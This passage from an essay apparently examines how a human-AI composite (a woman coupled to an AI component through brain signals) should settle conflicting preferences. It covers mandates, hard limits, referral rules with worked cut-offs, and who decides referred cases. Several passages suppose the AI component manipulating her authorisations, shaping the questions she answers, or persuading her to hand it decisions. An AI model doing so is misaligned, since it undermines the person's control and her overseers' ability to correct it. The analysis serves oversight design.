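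Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes a detailed scheme of this kind for personal AI assistants that stay coupled to a user's situation for long periods and might read her brain signals. The assistant acts under a *mandate*, a record of what she has authorised it to do, which she can revoke. Software that doesn't learn enforces the hard limits, so the assistant cannot gradually learn its way around them. When several parties set hard limits, the assistant must respect them all. If the user allows payments of up to $5,000 and her bank allows up to $3,000, the assistant may pay up to $3,000.

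Dias Ferreira treats preferences differently. When they conflict, he says the assistant must not silently average them and needs an explicit rule that someone is accountable for. This would count against a composite that blended its components' preferences using an undisclosed weight. But he doesn't say what the rule should be, he reports no experiments, and his scheme assumes that a user authorises a separate assistant. If the AI component can stimulate the woman's brain, it may influence what she authorises. A mandate would protect her better if she could loosen it only after a week without stimulation.

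A manufacturer could, and probably should, follow both sets of advice. The disagreement would show up when money was short, or when a device had passed 10,000 tests and its makers wanted to ship it without limits.

### Acting only when the ascriptions agree

Designers could also accept that several goal ascriptions fit the composite and have it act only when all of them call for the same action. Otherwise, it would refer the choice to someone. PabloAMC's cautious agent behaves somewhat like this.

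We can work this out for the composite whose choices put the human's weight, w, between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the human favours A with strength ΔH and the AI component favours B with strength m (the size of ΔM, ignoring its minus sign). A wins when w·ΔH is greater than (1−w)·m, or in other words when

ΔH / m > (1−w) / w

The right-hand side is 4 when w is 0.2 and a quarter when w is 0.8. If ΔH is at least four times m, every weight in the range favours A, so the pair does A. If ΔH is at most a quarter of m, every weight favours B, so the pair does B. Between those two values, some acceptable weights favour A and others favour B, so the pair refers the choice.

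Suppose the human prefers A by 2 (ΔH = +2) and the AI prefers B by 1 (ΔM = −1). A wins only if 2w > 1 − w, so the human's weight w must be more than one third. The range includes both 0.25, which gives B, and 0.5, which gives A, so the pair refers the choice even though the human's preference is stronger.

The choice of units makes no difference to these verdicts. In the units four times finer from the earlier table, w lies between 0.5 and about 0.94, so the cut-offs fall from 4 and 1/4 to 1 and 1/16. The ratio and the cut-offs have all shrunk by the same factor:

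| ΔH | ΔM, original units | ΔH / m | ΔM, finer units | ΔH / m | Verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | −1 | 8 | −4 | 2 | Do A |
| +2 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 0.5 | Refer |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −4 | 0.25 | Refer |
| +1 | −5 | 0.2 | −20 | 0.05 | Do B |

The rule therefore gives definite instructions even though there is no answer to which component has more weight. But engineers have to convert the cut-offs along with the units. Suppose a software update makes the AI component report its preferences in the finer units, but nobody converts the cut-offs. The ratio in the third row is now 0.25, so the pair does B, which the AI component prefers, instead of referring the choice as it did before, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

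The rule's most obvious drawback is the number of referrals. Suppose that, when the components conflict, each preference's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, independently of the other's. The pair would then refer 75% of its conflicts. If further conflict tests narrowed w to between 0.4 and 0.6, the cut-offs would be 1.5 and two thirds, and the pair would refer about a third. The deflationist's tests would therefore reduce referrals by removing the part of the uncertainty that was only underdetermination.

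Too many questions can wear people out. PsyPost's *brain controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload* describes a study that compared ways of dividing control of a robot between the user and the machine. People who had to manage its navigation, choice of objects and actions had a higher workload and did worse. Full automation was easier for users, but it succeeded at only 66.7% of tasks and left them feeling less in control. Shared control succeeded at 80% and preserved more of their sense of agency. A woman who gets 30 questions a day may well start saying yes to all of them, though steering a robot isn't the same as deciding close conflicts.

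Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*. They want AI agents that interpret brain signals to report their confidence and ask when a signal is ambiguous. They also raise the objection that users would become supervisors, since correcting a mistake can take several rounds of questions over a slow interface. They reply that better models and learning from corrections will reduce this work. That may be true of misread signals, but a better model cannot remove a referral that arises because the woman and the AI component want different things.

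The rule also depends on which ascriptions count as acceptable. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, the pair would refer every conflict. If the manufacturer accepted only weights between 0.2 and 0.3, the pair would do B unless the woman's preference was more than about 2.3 times as strong as the AI component's. In the case of +2 and −1, the pair would then do what the AI component prefers, without a referral. So whoever chooses the acceptable ascriptions has a good deal of power over the pair. They also have to exclude absurd ones, since an ascription on which the woman wants the opposite of what she seems to want would block almost everything.

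### Who decides the referred cases

Somebody has to decide the cases that the pair refers. Suppose the woman does, and she chooses A whenever she prefers it. She then gets her way in every conflict where her preference is more than a quarter as strong as the AI component's, as she would if w were 0.8. If the AI component decided the referred cases in its own favour, the pair would behave as if w were 0.2. The rule therefore only postpones the question of who has more weight until the designers choose who decides those cases.

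The narrow governance question of who decides needs a determinate answer. Designers can choose someone to decide and write that choice into the software without first discovering whose goals the composite has been serving.

Most of the recent proposals put the human in charge. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says that people should set an AI system's goals and keep final authority over crucial choices, especially those that affect lives or social justice, and that their choices must actually shape the outcome. Farhadi and colleagues describe the human as the team's leader, who sets the objectives, makes strategic decisions at critical moments and steps in when something goes wrong. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó measure how far the human's pattern of choices differs from the AI system's. Below one threshold the two count as agreeing, above a second they count as disagreeing, and in between the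 rule depends on the situation. In the version they develop, called human arbitration, the human has the final say and the AI system learns to match how often she makes each choice. If she chooses cash 70% of the time, the system will learn to do so too. This should reduce conflicts, but the system would also copy her bad habits.

Letting the human decide may not be enough in a composite. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (2026) raises the question of whether words that a language model produces from someone's brain signals express her will or are a product of the developer, who chose the model's design, training data and objectives. It recommends that developers make the model's inferences explainable to the user and that she check them critically. But if she can speak only through the model, her corrections have to go through it as well. A referral would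 have the same weakness if the AI component worded the question and decoded her reply. As with the veto test, she would need a channel that bypasses that component.

Another option is to bring in someone else. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and an AI system judge a case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. At least one human therefore approves every final decision. Across six datasets, this did better than relying on people alone, and at lower cost. However, the first person can still be overruled if the second sides with the AI system. In a composite, the first two judgements might also not be independent, since the AI component may have shaped what the woman thinks. A stranger who is good at questions with right answers may not know what she wants, so her sister might be a better choice.

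Whoever decides, the rule needs a deadline for answering and a default if no answer comes. Suppose the market crashes while the woman is asleep, and the pair must do nothing until she answers. She would want to sell, but the pair keeps the shares, as the AI component preferred. A default of doing nothing settles every unanswered case in favor of whichever component prefers things as they are.

The woman could cover all of this in the instructions she writes before her operation. She might reserve decisions about money for herself when she is awake, leave them to her sister when she is not, and let the AI component handle her appointments. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* similarly recommends that ordinary AI agents let users set the points at which their approval is needed. The woman should also say who may change these arrangements later, because an AI component that could persuade her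 to let it decide the referred cases would not need to remove her.
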